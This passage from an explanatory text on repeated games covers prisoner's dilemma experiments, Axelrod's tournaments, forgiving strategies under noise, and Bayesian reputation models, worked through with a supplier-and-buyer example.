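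People use punishment to sustain cooperation, but a calculating player would not always carry out the threats they rely on. Suppose the supplier and the buyer both follow tit for tat and the supplier cheats once. The buyer cheats in the next deal, the supplier in the one after, and so on, and each earns an average of 4 a deal. The buyer would do better to ignore the first offence and go back to earning 10 a deal.

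### When players know which round is last

People might cooperate more at a higher δ only because the games are longer, not because they have future rounds to lose. To separate the two explanations, Dal Bó had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play games with a random end and games with a known end of the same expected length. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in each round, after players had gained some experience.

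| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random end, four rounds on average | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Exactly four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |

In the last round of the fixed-length game, people cooperated about as often as in a game played only once, where the rate was 9 or 10 per cent. In the first round, they cooperated less than in the game of random length, although both games had the same number of rounds ahead on average.

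Dal Bó also used two similar payoff tables, but the continuation chance needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium was 0.54 under the first and 0.45 under the second. At a continuation chance of 0.5, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds under the first table and 19 per cent under the second, though few players can have calculated the thresholds. When the game was played only once, the second table produced no more cooperation than the first, so the difference doesn't come from more generous players or more attractive payoffs.

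Cooperation does not collapse at once when players know which round is the last, although backward induction implies that it should. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2018) pooled experiments of this kind and, as Dal Bó and Fréchette report, found that cooperation in the last round always fell close to zero. But under some payoffs people cooperate a great deal in the early rounds, and cooperation unravels slowly even among experienced players.

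### What players believe about each other

To find out why, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players in each round how likely their partner was to cooperate. One group played exactly eight rounds, and the other had a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. The researchers chose payoffs that would make both groups start out about equally cooperative, so that any difference in their thinking would show up in their beliefs.

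Players' beliefs about their partners were mostly accurate. After seven rounds of unbroken cooperation, players in the fixed-length game put the chance that their partner would cooperate in the eighth round below 60 per cent, while those in the open-ended game put it above 95 per cent. In both games, players who cooperated in the first round and met a defection lowered their estimate of the chance that their partner would cooperate next by more than 40 percentage points.

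Players' errors in predicting their partners were small but had large effects. Aoyagi and colleagues found that players in the fixed-length game were a little too optimistic about the last few rounds. Someone who expects the partner to cooperate until round seven has no reason to defect in round five. About 80 per cent of players held beliefs that made it seem best to cooperate for longer than was actually best against the people they faced. In the open-ended game, players were a little too pessimistic at the start. Their beliefs also continued to differ widely, even after many matches, because they seldom saw situations in which the common strategies lead to different actions. A player who always defects, for example, never learns how a conditional cooperator treats a partner who cooperates.

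In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gill and Rosokha, 2024), 394 students chose one of ten strategies before each of 25 matches, and a computer then made their moves. In the first and last matches they also estimated how many others had chosen each strategy. Those who expected more cooperation chose more cooperative strategies. In the first match, about half chose a strategy whose expected payoff, given their beliefs, was at least 95 per cent of the highest available. Students who described themselves as trusting cooperated more by the end. Gill and Rosokha attribute this to learning, as trusting players reacted more strongly to cooperative partners and distrustful players to uncooperative ones.

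Gill and Rosokha (2026) later returned to these data in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* to study how far ahead players reason. A level-1 player expects others to choose at random and responds to that, while a level-2 player expects others to be level-1 players and responds to them. In the first match, 187 of the 394 players expected others to choose roughly at random, as a level-1 player would, but only 113 did in the last match. The share whose choices and beliefs fitted only level 2 rose from 20 to 33 per cent, and players who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to be in this group.

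Deeper reasoning did not in itself make people more cooperative. When the payoffs made cooperation barely an equilibrium, 84 per cent of level-2 players chose to always defect in the first match. When the payoffs strongly favored cooperation, none of them chose a strategy that opens with a defection. The classification is rough, since about a third of players fitted neither level and many fitted both. Still, the results suggest why rules that make honesty profitable may work better on experienced traders than on new ones.

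### Are cooperators simply kind?

All of this assumes that people cooperate because they earn more by doing so. They might also cooperate because they care about their partner, and Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) tested this in *Who cooperates in repeated games*. In their experiment, 278 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Afterwards they could share six dollars with a stranger who could do nothing in return, and about 45 per cent gave something.

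Generous players cooperated more than selfish players only in the version of the game where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Where it was, generosity barely predicted who cooperated, and selfish players were, if anything, slightly less likely to defect all the time. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because the difference between the two versions was statistically significant only after the experimenters controlled for characteristics such as age and gender.

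Dreber and colleagues also calculated how altruists would play. Altruism would explain the cooperation in the version where it didn't pay if players valued a partner's earnings at 22 per cent of their own. But in the most rewarding version, such altruists would cooperate unconditionally or forgive two defections in a row, and few people did either. In a questionnaire, at least three quarters of players in the versions where cooperation could pay rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the other person. In those versions, though, people who gave more weight to doing the morally right thing also cooperated more.

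Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a more direct test by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens, in which players chose what to do if a round was the last and what to do if it was not. The last-round choice resembles that of Hofstadter's buyer, who secretly learns that the dealer is dying. People defected more often when the round was the last, and few cooperated in a last round even when they knew that their partner was cooperating. Much of what looks like loyalty in a continuing relationship therefore depends on the expectation that it will continue.

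### A norm of trusting strangers

People do trust strangers they will never meet again, however, and kindness is not the only other possible reason. *Trust versus Rationality* (Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, 2025) describes a one-sided game like the buyer's prepaid order. A player can keep 5 dollars or hand them to a stranger, who then has 20 dollars and can return 10 or keep everything. In two studies, players on average estimated the chance of getting money back at 45 and 59 per cent, but said they would need a chance of 62 and 75 per cent to accept the same bet in a lottery. Going by their own answers, about 30 per cent should have handed over the money, but 64 and 56 per cent did.

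Dunning and colleagues argue that people feel they ought to trust, because refusing would insult the other person. The share of players who handed over their money fell from 67 to 44 per cent when a coin flip, rather than the partner, decided whether it came back, although the coin offered slightly better odds. Players considered how likely their partner was to deal honestly, but many handed over the money even when the probability was too low to justify the risk.

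The norm seems to be much weaker in the prisoner's dilemma. With the same amounts at stake, 63 and 56 per cent trusted in the one-sided game, but only 31 and 36 per cent cooperated when both players chose at once. Dunning and colleagues concede that their second game was not a true prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expected cooperation gained nothing by defecting. The low rate is more striking for that reason, since these players had less reason to defect than the supplier and the buyer do. The norm may therefore help explain why a buyer places a first order with a stranger. It does less to explain why the supplier delivers, because when players chose in complete privacy, they trusted just as often but fewer partners honored that trust.

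### Playing against a machine

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) removed kindness and doubt about the partner as motives by having people play against a computer that they knew followed grim trigger. Cooperating earned more than defecting only if the chance of another round was above 0.5. In the first round, 9.5 per cent cooperated when that chance was 0.1 and 76 per cent when it was 0.7. The prospect of future rounds must therefore be enough to produce most of the increase in cooperation.

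But 24 per cent defected at 0.7, when cooperating was plainly better and players had nothing to fear from their partner, so doubt about others can't explain their choice. Many players also cooperated at first and then defected partway through a match. They may have guessed that the end was near, although the chance of another round never changed. People with higher scores on a reasoning test switched like this more often, even though they earned more overall.

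Just over half of the players made the opposite mistake at least once by defecting and later going back to cooperating. That might be a sensible attempt to make peace with a human partner, but a partner who follows grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, so each attempt only cost the player money.

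## How should one respond when a partner seems to cheat?

Under grim trigger, one bad delivery permanently ends honest trade. A buyer who ignores every bad delivery gives the supplier no reason to send good ones. Most people would choose something in between, and around 1980 Robert Axelrod held a contest to find out what works best.

### Axelrod's tournaments

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes a tournament in which Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and received fourteen. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each and two that always defected would score 200 each.

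Tit for tat, the simplest program, won with an average of 504 points. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted it. Tit for tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it never defects more often than the partner does. It won because many different programs cooperated with it often, while its rivals fell into long stretches of mutual defection with each other. Eight programs never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds, and they took the top eight places with averages of 472 to 504. The best of the others averaged 401. Grim trigger came last of the eight.

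Axelrod published his analysis and ran a second tournament, this time without telling entrants how long a match would last. He received 62 entries from six countries and added a random program, for a total of 63. Rapoport entered tit for tat again and won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs never defected first, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen.

After the first tournament, Axelrod calculated that an even milder program, tit for two tats, would have won it. Tit for two tats defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, and it came 24th. Other people had written programs to exploit mild partners. One of them, Tester, defects in the first round. If the partner retaliates, Tester cooperates again and plays tit for tat. If not, it soon starts defecting every other round, and tit for two tats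 never retaliates against that pattern. But Tester came only 46th, because it lost so much against programs that retaliated.

Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to five properties. It never defects first, retaliates at once, returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does, doesn't try to outscore the partner, and is simple enough for the partner to understand.

Axelrod ran his second tournament only once, with five matches per pair, so luck may have affected the result. Knight and colleagues got the surviving Fortran versions of its programs to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the time, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31 per cent. Borufsen's program is a more elaborate tit for tat with ways to escape from a cycle of retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the partner seems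 random or very uncooperative, and stops cooperating if so.

The original field favored tit for tat. Many entrants had read about its first victory and wrote programs that would cooperate well with it, and the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves. Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament with 209 newer strategies added, in which tit for tat did not reach the top sixteen. Researchers had trained most of the leading strategies by computer. Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman argue in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015) that tit for tat's win also depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs. In one of their tests, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, programs competed in small groups and the group winners met in a final. The programs that had come second and sixth in Axelrod's first tournament did considerably better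 than tit for tat.

### What one mistake does

In Axelrod's tournaments, every move reached the partner as the program intended. In trade, a firm can seem to cheat by mistake, as when a worker packs the wrong box. One of Axelrod's matches shows how isolated defections can end cooperation. A program called Joss played tit for tat, except that it defected at random a tenth of the time after its partner had cooperated. Against tit for tat, it did this in round 6, and the two programs then took turns defecting. After it did so again in round 25, both defected in every remaining round. They finished with 236 and 241 points instead of the roughly 600 each they could have earned by cooperating throughout.

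If the supplier and the buyer both followed tit for tat and a packer sent junk by accident in the second deal, the mistake would have done as much damage as Joss's deliberate cheating.

| Deal | Supplier | Buyer | Supplier's profit | Buyer's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | honest | honest | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | sends junk by accident | honest | 16 | −8 |
| 3 | honest | cheats | −8 | 16 |
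| 4 | cheats | honest | 16 | −8 |
| 5 | honest | cheats | −8 | 16 |

This goes on until somebody makes another mistake. If that trader cheats when it was time to be honest, both traders then cheat in every deal. If that trader is honest when it was time to cheat, both return to honest trade.

To see where this leads, treat the traders' moves as two separate chains. One chain contains the supplier's moves in odd-numbered deals and the buyer's moves in even-numbered ones, and the other chain contains the rest. Under tit for tat, each move copies the one before it in the same chain. A mistake switches a chain from honesty to cheating or back, and the chain stays that way until the next mistake. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, each chain spends half its time honest in the long run. Mistakes in one chain don't affect the other, so the traders spend a quarter of their deals in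 each of the four possible outcomes. The average profit per deal is then

(10 + 16 − 8 + 0)/4 = 4.5,

compared with 10 without mistakes. Two traders who tossed coins to decide would do just as well.

This is true no matter how rare the mistakes are, as long as some occur. Their frequency affects only how quickly the damage builds up. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the average profit is about 6.4 by the 50th deal and 4.7 by the 150th. Two traders who expect only ten deals would lose much less.

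Knight and colleagues also reran Axelrod's second tournament with one move in a hundred reversed. Cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and Borufsen's program, which can escape from cycles of retaliation, finished ahead of tit for tat in tenth place. Similarly, *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports that in a model of evolving populations, when players follow fixed rules that depend only on the partner's last move, repetition strongly favors cooperation if there are no errors but stops favoring it once there are any.

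### Four ways to recover

Theorists have proposed several changes to tit for tat that would stop the cycle. Each has a drawback when the partner really is a cheat.

A trader who follows **generous tit for tat** is always honest after an honest deal, and after being cheated is still honest with some fixed probability. That probability shouldn't be so high that cheating pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a formula that Per Molander worked out in 1985:

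min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Each term in the formula limits how often the buyer can forgive. In the running example, a supplier who cheats once gains 6 but loses 18 in the next deal if the buyer retaliates, so the buyer must retaliate at least a third of the time and can forgive at most two times out of three. A supplier who always cheats earns 16 whenever the buyer forgives, which averages more than the 10 from honesty if the buyer forgives more than five times in eight. The lower limit applies, so the buyer can forgive 62.5 per cent of the time if the traders are very patient, or 50 per cent at δ = 0.75. At 62.5 per cent, an accidental bad delivery leads to only 0.6 further acts of cheating on average. With Axelrod's payoffs the formula gives one third, although the encyclopedia gives 25 per cent.

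Under **contrite tit for tat**, a trader who cheats by accident accepts the partner's retaliation in the next deal and stays honest. A trader who is cheated without deserving it cheats until the partner is honest again. In the table above, the supplier would be honest in the fourth deal instead of cheating, and the buyer would be honest too. The supplier would have made up for the mistake by delivering sound goods once without payment, as in van Damme's punishment.

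This works only if traders know about their own mistakes. If the supplier sends sound goods and the carrier loses them, the supplier sees a payment bounce for no apparent reason and retaliates, and the cycle of retaliation starts as before.

A trader who follows **tit for two tats** cheats only after the partner has cheated twice in a row, so a single accident doesn't provoke retaliation. A supplier can exploit this by cheating in every other deal, as Tester did. The buyer never retaliates, and the supplier averages 13 a deal while the buyer averages 1.

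A trader who follows **win-stay, lose-shift** is honest if both traders did the same thing last time and cheats otherwise. The trader therefore repeats a move that earned 16 or 10 and changes one that earned 0 or −8. If both traders follow this strategy, an accidental bad delivery leads both to cheat once and then return to honesty. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1993) found that it did unexpectedly well in simulated evolution, partly because it corrects mistakes and partly because it exploits partners who always cooperate. But it returns to honesty whenever both traders have cheated, so a constant cheat can exploit it in every second deal.

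The next table shows how the rules perform in the running example. The middle column is the long-run average profit when both traders follow the rule and one move in a hundred goes wrong. For contrite tit for tat, this figure assumes that traders notice their own mistakes.

| Rule | Average profit with a partner who follows the same rule | Loss to a partner who always cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
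| Tit for tat | 4.5 | 8, once |
| Generous tit for tat | 9.8 | 8 at first, then 5 a deal on average |
| Contrite tit for tat | 9.8 | 8, once |
| Tit for two tats | 9.9 | 8, twice |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9.7 | 8 in every second deal |

All four changes recover nearly everything that tit for tat loses to mistakes, so the choice among them depends mainly on the partner. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity is highly effective when the other players haven't adapted to mistakes, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster when they have. In another tournament, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being altered, and tit for tat came sixth out of 21, behind tit for two tats.

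Generosity helps only while mistakes are fairly rare. If nearly half of all moves were mistakes, a partner's behavior would hardly depend on one's own, and always cheating would be the best reply.

### What people do when accidents happen

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), studied how people deal with such mistakes. They had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. In most sessions the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players knew this, and knew when it had reversed their own move, but saw only what the partner's move had become. They couldn't talk to each other. (The 278 players whose generosity the last section described were part of this experiment.)

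The experiment used four sets of payoffs, with ℓ equal to g in each. When g was 2, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds. When g was 1, 0.67 or 0.33, cooperation could be an equilibrium, and players cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent of rounds.

In those three conditions, players who had been cooperating with their partner ignored the partner's first defection 63 to 67 per cent of the time. With g at 0.33 and no computer errors, they did so only 42 per cent of the time. With errors in one move in sixteen, they did so 77 per cent of the time. Many players said afterwards that they had taken the first defection for an error. When g was 2, players ignored the first defection much less often, though the paper gives the figure as 17 per cent in one place and 29 per cent in another.

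Players were slower to return to cooperation once they had started to retaliate. In the three cooperative conditions, they cooperated in the round after punishing a partner 18 to 33 per cent of the time, and more often when g was 0.67 or 0.33 than when it was 1.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people used and simulated how many points each strategy would earn against that mix of players. The table gives each strategy's average score per match.

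| Strategy | g = 2 | g = 1 | g = 0.67 | g = 0.33 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Grim trigger, but only after two bad rounds in a row | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Tit for tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.72 | 6.34 | 12.05 | 25.36 |

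The supplier and the buyer, with g = 0.6 and ℓ = 0.8, are closest to the third column. There, grim trigger earned 16 per cent less than tit for two tats, because it ended cooperation with many partners who had done nothing wrong. In each of the three cooperative conditions, the best strategy that people actually used ignored a single defection. When g was 1, it was the two-round version of grim trigger, which never cooperates again once it has started to punish. When g was lower, the best strategies also went back to cooperating after punishing.

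Tolerance did badly when g was 2, because many players always defected and overlooking their first defection only led to a second loss. Tolerance can also be exploited. In the cooperative conditions, a player could have earned slightly more by defecting in the first round and then playing tolerantly, but the gain was only 0.2 per cent when g was 0.33, and nobody seems to have done this.

Tit for tat was rare, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift, even where it was an equilibrium. Win-stay, lose-shift did poorly against the strategies people did use, so players were right to avoid it. Yet 23 per cent of players always defected when g was 0.33, although this earned nearly a third less than tit for two tats. Some of them had hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more.

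Colin Camerer and colleagues replicated the study in 2016. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as a success because the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. The replication tested only that effect, so it doesn't confirm the estimated share of each strategy.

### Why honest partners sometimes get punished

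Tolerance must have a limit, because a supplier who knows that the buyer will blame every bad batch on the carrier can send junk each month. A buyer who can't tell accidents from cheating must therefore penalize some accidents to deter cheating. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models this problem in a cartel. Each firm has agreed to limit its output to keep the price up, but can't see what the others produce. It sees only the market price, which may fall because a rival has cheated or because customers are buying less. In the model, the firms keep to the agreement until the price drops below a certain level, then compete normally for a fixed time, and then return to the agreement. No firm cheats, because the price wars make cheating unprofitable, but weak demand still sets off a price war from time to time.

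The same thing can happen to the supplier and the buyer. Suppose the carrier ruins one in ten of an honest supplier's batches, the buyer can't tell a ruined batch from junk, and junk is always visibly bad. After any bad batch, the two stop trading for one month and then start again. The supplier's δ is 0.9. If V is the value to the supplier of being honest from now on, then

V = 10 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 0.9V), which gives V ≈ 91.7.

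A supplier who sends junk gets 16 now, nothing next month and V after that, which is worth 16 + 0.81V, or about 90.3. Honesty is worth slightly more, so the supplier is honest. But the two still lose a month's trade after about one delivery in ten, which lowers the supplier's average profit from 10 to about 9.2 a month.

The threat to stop trading after a bad batch makes cheating unprofitable, so when a bad batch arrives, the buyer knows that the carrier ruined it and the supplier didn't cheat. The buyer still has a reason to stop trading, because if it excused every bad batch, cheating would become profitable.

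The cost rises quickly as the evidence becomes less reliable. If the carrier ruined four batches in ten, a one-month pause would no longer deter cheating. A two-month pause would be just long enough, but the supplier's average profit would be only 5.9. Better packing or a more careful carrier would therefore save the traders more than the value of the ruined goods, because shorter pauses would then be enough to deter cheating.

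A refund wastes less than a pause in trade, because trade continues and the buyer receives what the supplier loses. Suppose the supplier pays the buyer 7 on the spot for every bad batch. An honest supplier pays this one time in ten and a cheat pays it every time, so cheating costs an extra 6.3 on average and gains only 6. But the buyer can now make money by complaining about good batches. A pause doesn't create this temptation, because the buyer also gives up a month's trade. Refunds therefore work best when the buyer can prove the fault, for example by sending the goods back.

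Traders can also ask what happened, which the players at Harvard couldn't do. A supplier who admits a packing mistake and replaces the batch at once is doing what contrite tit for tat requires, so the buyer has no need to retaliate. If the supplier blames the carrier, the buyer can check the packaging or the carrier's records.

If the cause remains unclear, the experiment suggests letting one bad batch pass when the trade is worth much more than the gain from cheating, and being stricter when it isn't. But a buyer who reacts only to two bad batches in a row can miss a supplier who cheats every other month, so it is safer to count bad batches over a year. If the carrier ruins one batch in ten, an honest supplier who ships monthly has about an 11 per cent chance of three or more bad batches in a year, and about one chance in 1,800 of six or more. A supplier who cheats every other month will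 have at least six. A supplier who knows the buyer's limit can still cheat up to it, so the buyer may do better to keep the number private.

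## How does a record of honest dealing become a reputation?

Under grim trigger, the supplier has a good reputation until the first bad delivery and a bad one forever after. This works even if the buyer has no opinion of the supplier's character. The record matters because both traders expect it to matter. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, points out that "reputation" here merely describes one of the game's many equilibria.

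A person's reputation usually means what others infer about their character from their record. Economists model this by supposing that a supplier is either an honest type, who keeps agreements even when cheating is profitable, or an opportunist, who keeps them only while doing so is profitable. Only the supplier knows which type they are. The supplier's reputation is the probability the buyer assigns to the supplier being the honest type.

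The two meanings can imply different responses to a bad delivery. A buyer who follows grim trigger stops trading even if certain that it will never happen again, while a buyer who goes by the evidence stops only if the bad delivery makes further ones likely.

### What a good delivery proves

Suppose the buyer thinks that 20 in every 100 new suppliers are honest types and that an opportunist would send a sound first batch half the time. The 20 honest types all deliver, and so do 40 of the 80 opportunists. Of the 60 suppliers who send a sound batch, 20 are honest types, so after one good delivery the buyer should put the probability at one third. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If μ is the old probability and h is the chance that an opportunist delivers, the new probability is

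μ / (μ + (1 − μ)h).

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the total probability of a sound batch. If h, the chance that a seller who isn't honest sends a sound batch, stays at one half, further good deliveries raise the probability that the seller is honest to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. A single batch of junk lowers it to zero, because honest sellers in this example never send junk.

The strength of a good delivery as evidence of honesty depends on h, the probability the buyer gives to an opportunist delivering too. If h is 1, the delivery doesn't change the buyer's estimate of the chance that the seller is honest. Twenty sound batches that the buyer inspected before paying are therefore weak evidence, since almost any seller would have sent sound goods under those conditions.

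### Why an opportunist imitates an honest supplier

Now suppose the buyer pays in advance, so that only the supplier can cheat, and both know there will be exactly ten deals. If the buyer is sure that the supplier is an opportunist, backward induction rules out any trade. But suppose the buyer thinks there is a small probability μ that the supplier is an honest type. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore discounting and assume the buyer judges each deal separately, as ten different buyers who all knew the record would.

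An opportunist will cheat in the last deal, so the buyer buys only if μ is at least 4/9 (about 0.44), as in a single prepaid sale.

With two deals left and μ below 0.44, the opportunist in equilibrium must choose at random between delivering and cheating. If the opportunist were sure to deliver, a sound batch would prove nothing and the buyer would refuse the last deal, so it would be better to cheat at once for 16. If the opportunist were sure to cheat, a sound batch would prove honesty and the buyer would certainly buy again, so it would be better to deliver now for 10 and cheat next time for 16. The opportunist therefore delivers just often enough that a sound batch raises the buyer's belief to exactly 0.44, where the buyer is willing either to buy or to refuse.

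By Bayes' rule, the belief after a sound batch is μ divided by the total chance of a sound batch. For this to equal 4/9, the total chance must be μ/(4/9). The buyer will buy with two deals left if that chance is itself at least 4/9, which means

μ ≥ (4/9)², or about 0.20.

The same step works for longer series, so with n deals left the buyer needs only μ ≥ (4/9)ⁿ, which is about 1.7 per cent for five deals and 0.03 per cent for ten. A buyer who would risk a single deal only if the supplier had at least a 44 per cent chance of being honest by character will therefore begin a series of ten with a supplier whose chance is one in 3,000.

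The opportunist must also expect to earn the same from cheating and delivering to be willing to choose between them at random. Cheating now earns 16, and delivering now to cheat next time earns 10 + 16x, where x is the chance that the buyer buys next time. The two are equal when x is 3/8. The next table shows the whole course of play when the buyer starts with μ at 5 per cent, assuming that every deal so far has gone well.

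| Deal | Buyer's belief that the supplier is an honest type | Chance that the buyer buys | Chance that an opportunist delivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 6 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 5% | 100% | 55% |
| 8 | 9% | 38% | 39% |
| 9 | 20% | 38% | 31% |
| 10 | 44% | 38% | 0% |

For six deals the opportunist behaves exactly like an honest type. The buyer knows this, so she learns nothing about which type the seller is, but she buys anyway. The opportunist earns 76 on average over the ten deals, and would earn nothing if the buyer were certain that the seller was an opportunist. The buyer gains about 62.

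Over the last three deals, the buyer thinks better of the supplier but becomes less willing to buy, because fewer deals remain in which the supplier could lose anything by cheating. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) note in *Building trust* that, in the theory of games with a fixed end, trust also becomes less likely toward the end, even if the partner has a perfect record.

### The original proof

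*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) introduced this way of thinking to explain why people cooperate in experiments with a known last round. In the same year, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, applied it to Selten's chain store, which can deter rivals if they think there is some small probability that it always fights. In the prisoner's dilemma version, both players can cheat, and one of them thinks there is a small probability q that the other can only play tit for tat. In a business setting, the buyer could be the one in doubt, and the supplier a calculating trader who might pass for a tit for tat player.

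They proved that cheating can occur in only a limited number of deals, however long the series. They did not work out the exact course of play, which is very complicated near the end. Here is the argument with the supplier's and buyer's payoffs.

If the supplier ever cheats when tit for tat would have been honest, the buyer knows that the supplier is calculating. Cooperation then unravels, and the supplier earns at most 16 in that deal and nothing more. A buyer with n deals to go can be honest until the supplier cheats and then cheat every time. This earns 10n if the supplier really plays tit for tat and loses at most 8 if not, so it is worth at least 10qn − 8. A supplier who keeps copying the buyer's moves ends up at most 24 behind the buyer, because someone who copies suffers at most one more cheat than they commit. So copying must also be worth a lot when n is large. Allowing for the worst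 case at each step, the supplier sticks to tit for tat for certain as long as more than

2 + 6.4/q

deals remain. For q at 10 per cent that is 66 deals, whether the two plan to trade a hundred times or ten thousand. The true number is probably far smaller. Kreps and colleagues give a case in which their formula allows cheating in the last ten rounds, although it should happen only in the last one.

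The buyer doesn't even have to suspect that the supplier might be a tit for tat player. Suppose the buyer knows that the supplier is calculating, but the supplier isn't sure that the buyer knows. The supplier will then keep playing tit for tat, and the buyer will play along, because being "deceived" pays better than exposing the pretence. Kreps and colleagues show that one can add further layers of uncertainty about what the other side knows, and that cooperation lasts until near the end as long as doubt remains at some layer. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) observe in *Starting Small* that the argument would work even if principled people did not exist, though they think such people exist and are not especially rare.

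A serious objection is that the result depends on which unusual type of player one imagines. In *Lecture 9*, Wolitzky (2024) gives the example of a chain store that might be committed to sharing its market with every rival, a possibility that changes nothing. He also describes Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 result that a theorist can get almost any outcome better than that of the single game by choosing the right unusual type. Tit for tat is at least a natural choice, but a less mechanical one works less well. In their second model, Kreps and colleagues replaced the tit for tat player with people who enjoy honest dealing when the other side is honest too. Cooperation is then possible only if each trader thinks the other might be such a person, and mutual cheating throughout remains an equilibrium.

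### Do people behave this way?

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the one-sided version in a laboratory. In each of eight consecutive rounds, a lender decided whether to lend, and a borrower who received a loan either repaid it or kept the money. Most borrowers earned more by keeping the money, but the experimenters gave a few of them payoffs that made repaying the better choice, and lenders knew the odds of meeting one.

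After many repetitions, play looked roughly like the table above. Borrowers who stood to gain by cheating repaid in the early rounds and cheated more and more often later. But they repaid more often, and for longer, than predicted. The two economists calculated that this would make sense if lenders gave an extra 17 per cent chance to borrowers being trustworthy, on top of the chance set by the experimenters. They called this a "homemade" prior, a belief that players bring with them from outside the experiment.

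That explanation is plausible, but a theorist who can choose the size of the homemade belief after seeing the data can make the theory fit many results. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, tested it more strictly. They got much the same results with the original payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, play changed systematically, but in a direction the theory did not predict, and no homemade belief of the proposed kind could reconcile the theory with that change. Their data also implied a homemade belief of a different size.

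The theory makes some strange predictions about how payoffs affect behavior. In the example, suppose that the supplier's gain from cheating a buyer who has paid rises from 16 to 20. The chance that the buyer buys in each of the last deals must then rise from 3/8 to 1/2 to keep the supplier indifferent between cheating and dealing honestly. A real buyer would surely become more careful.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the two-sided version of the reputation theory. Some people played twenty ten-round games, each with a single partner, while others played 200 rounds and changed partners every round. People who kept their partner for ten rounds cooperated more, and more in the early rounds than in the late ones, as the theory implies. But people who changed partners also cooperated, at a steady rate over the 200 rounds.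 They had no reputation to protect, so Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people really are honest types. Players' beliefs about how many honest types there were seemed about right.

Other evidence fits the theory less well. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) note that with experience, Andreoni and Miller's players began to defect later, while those in an earlier experiment by Selten and Rolf Stoecker began to defect sooner. Cooper and colleagues compared single games with games of known length and, when they followed players individually, found that only about a quarter acted as reputation builders should. The theory seems to be broadly right that people are honest early and cheat late, but poor at predicting who cheats, when, and how this varies with the money at stake.

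### A supplier who outlasts the buyers

Most firms have no fixed last deal. Without one, almost anything can be an equilibrium, including one in which nobody trusts the supplier and the supplier never gives them a reason to. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that a small doubt about the supplier's type can rule out that outcome.

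In a modified version of the example, the supplier makes one batch a month before anyone orders. Sound goods cost 6 more to make than junk. Each month a new buyer, who knows the whole record, decides whether to buy without inspecting the batch. Afterwards everyone finds out whether it was sound, even if it went unsold. The supplier earns 10 by selling sound goods and 16 by selling junk, and loses 6 on a sound batch that nobody buys. Buyers initially think there is a 1 per cent chance that the supplier is the kind who always makes sound goods.

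A buyer who refuses must think that the chance of a sound batch is below 4/9. If the batch turns out to be sound after all, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the honest type by more than 9/4. Five such surprises take it from 1 per cent to at least 58 per cent, and a sixth would take it above 100, which is impossible. So at most five buyers can ever refuse a supplier who always makes sound goods. In general the limit is

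log μ / log(4/9),

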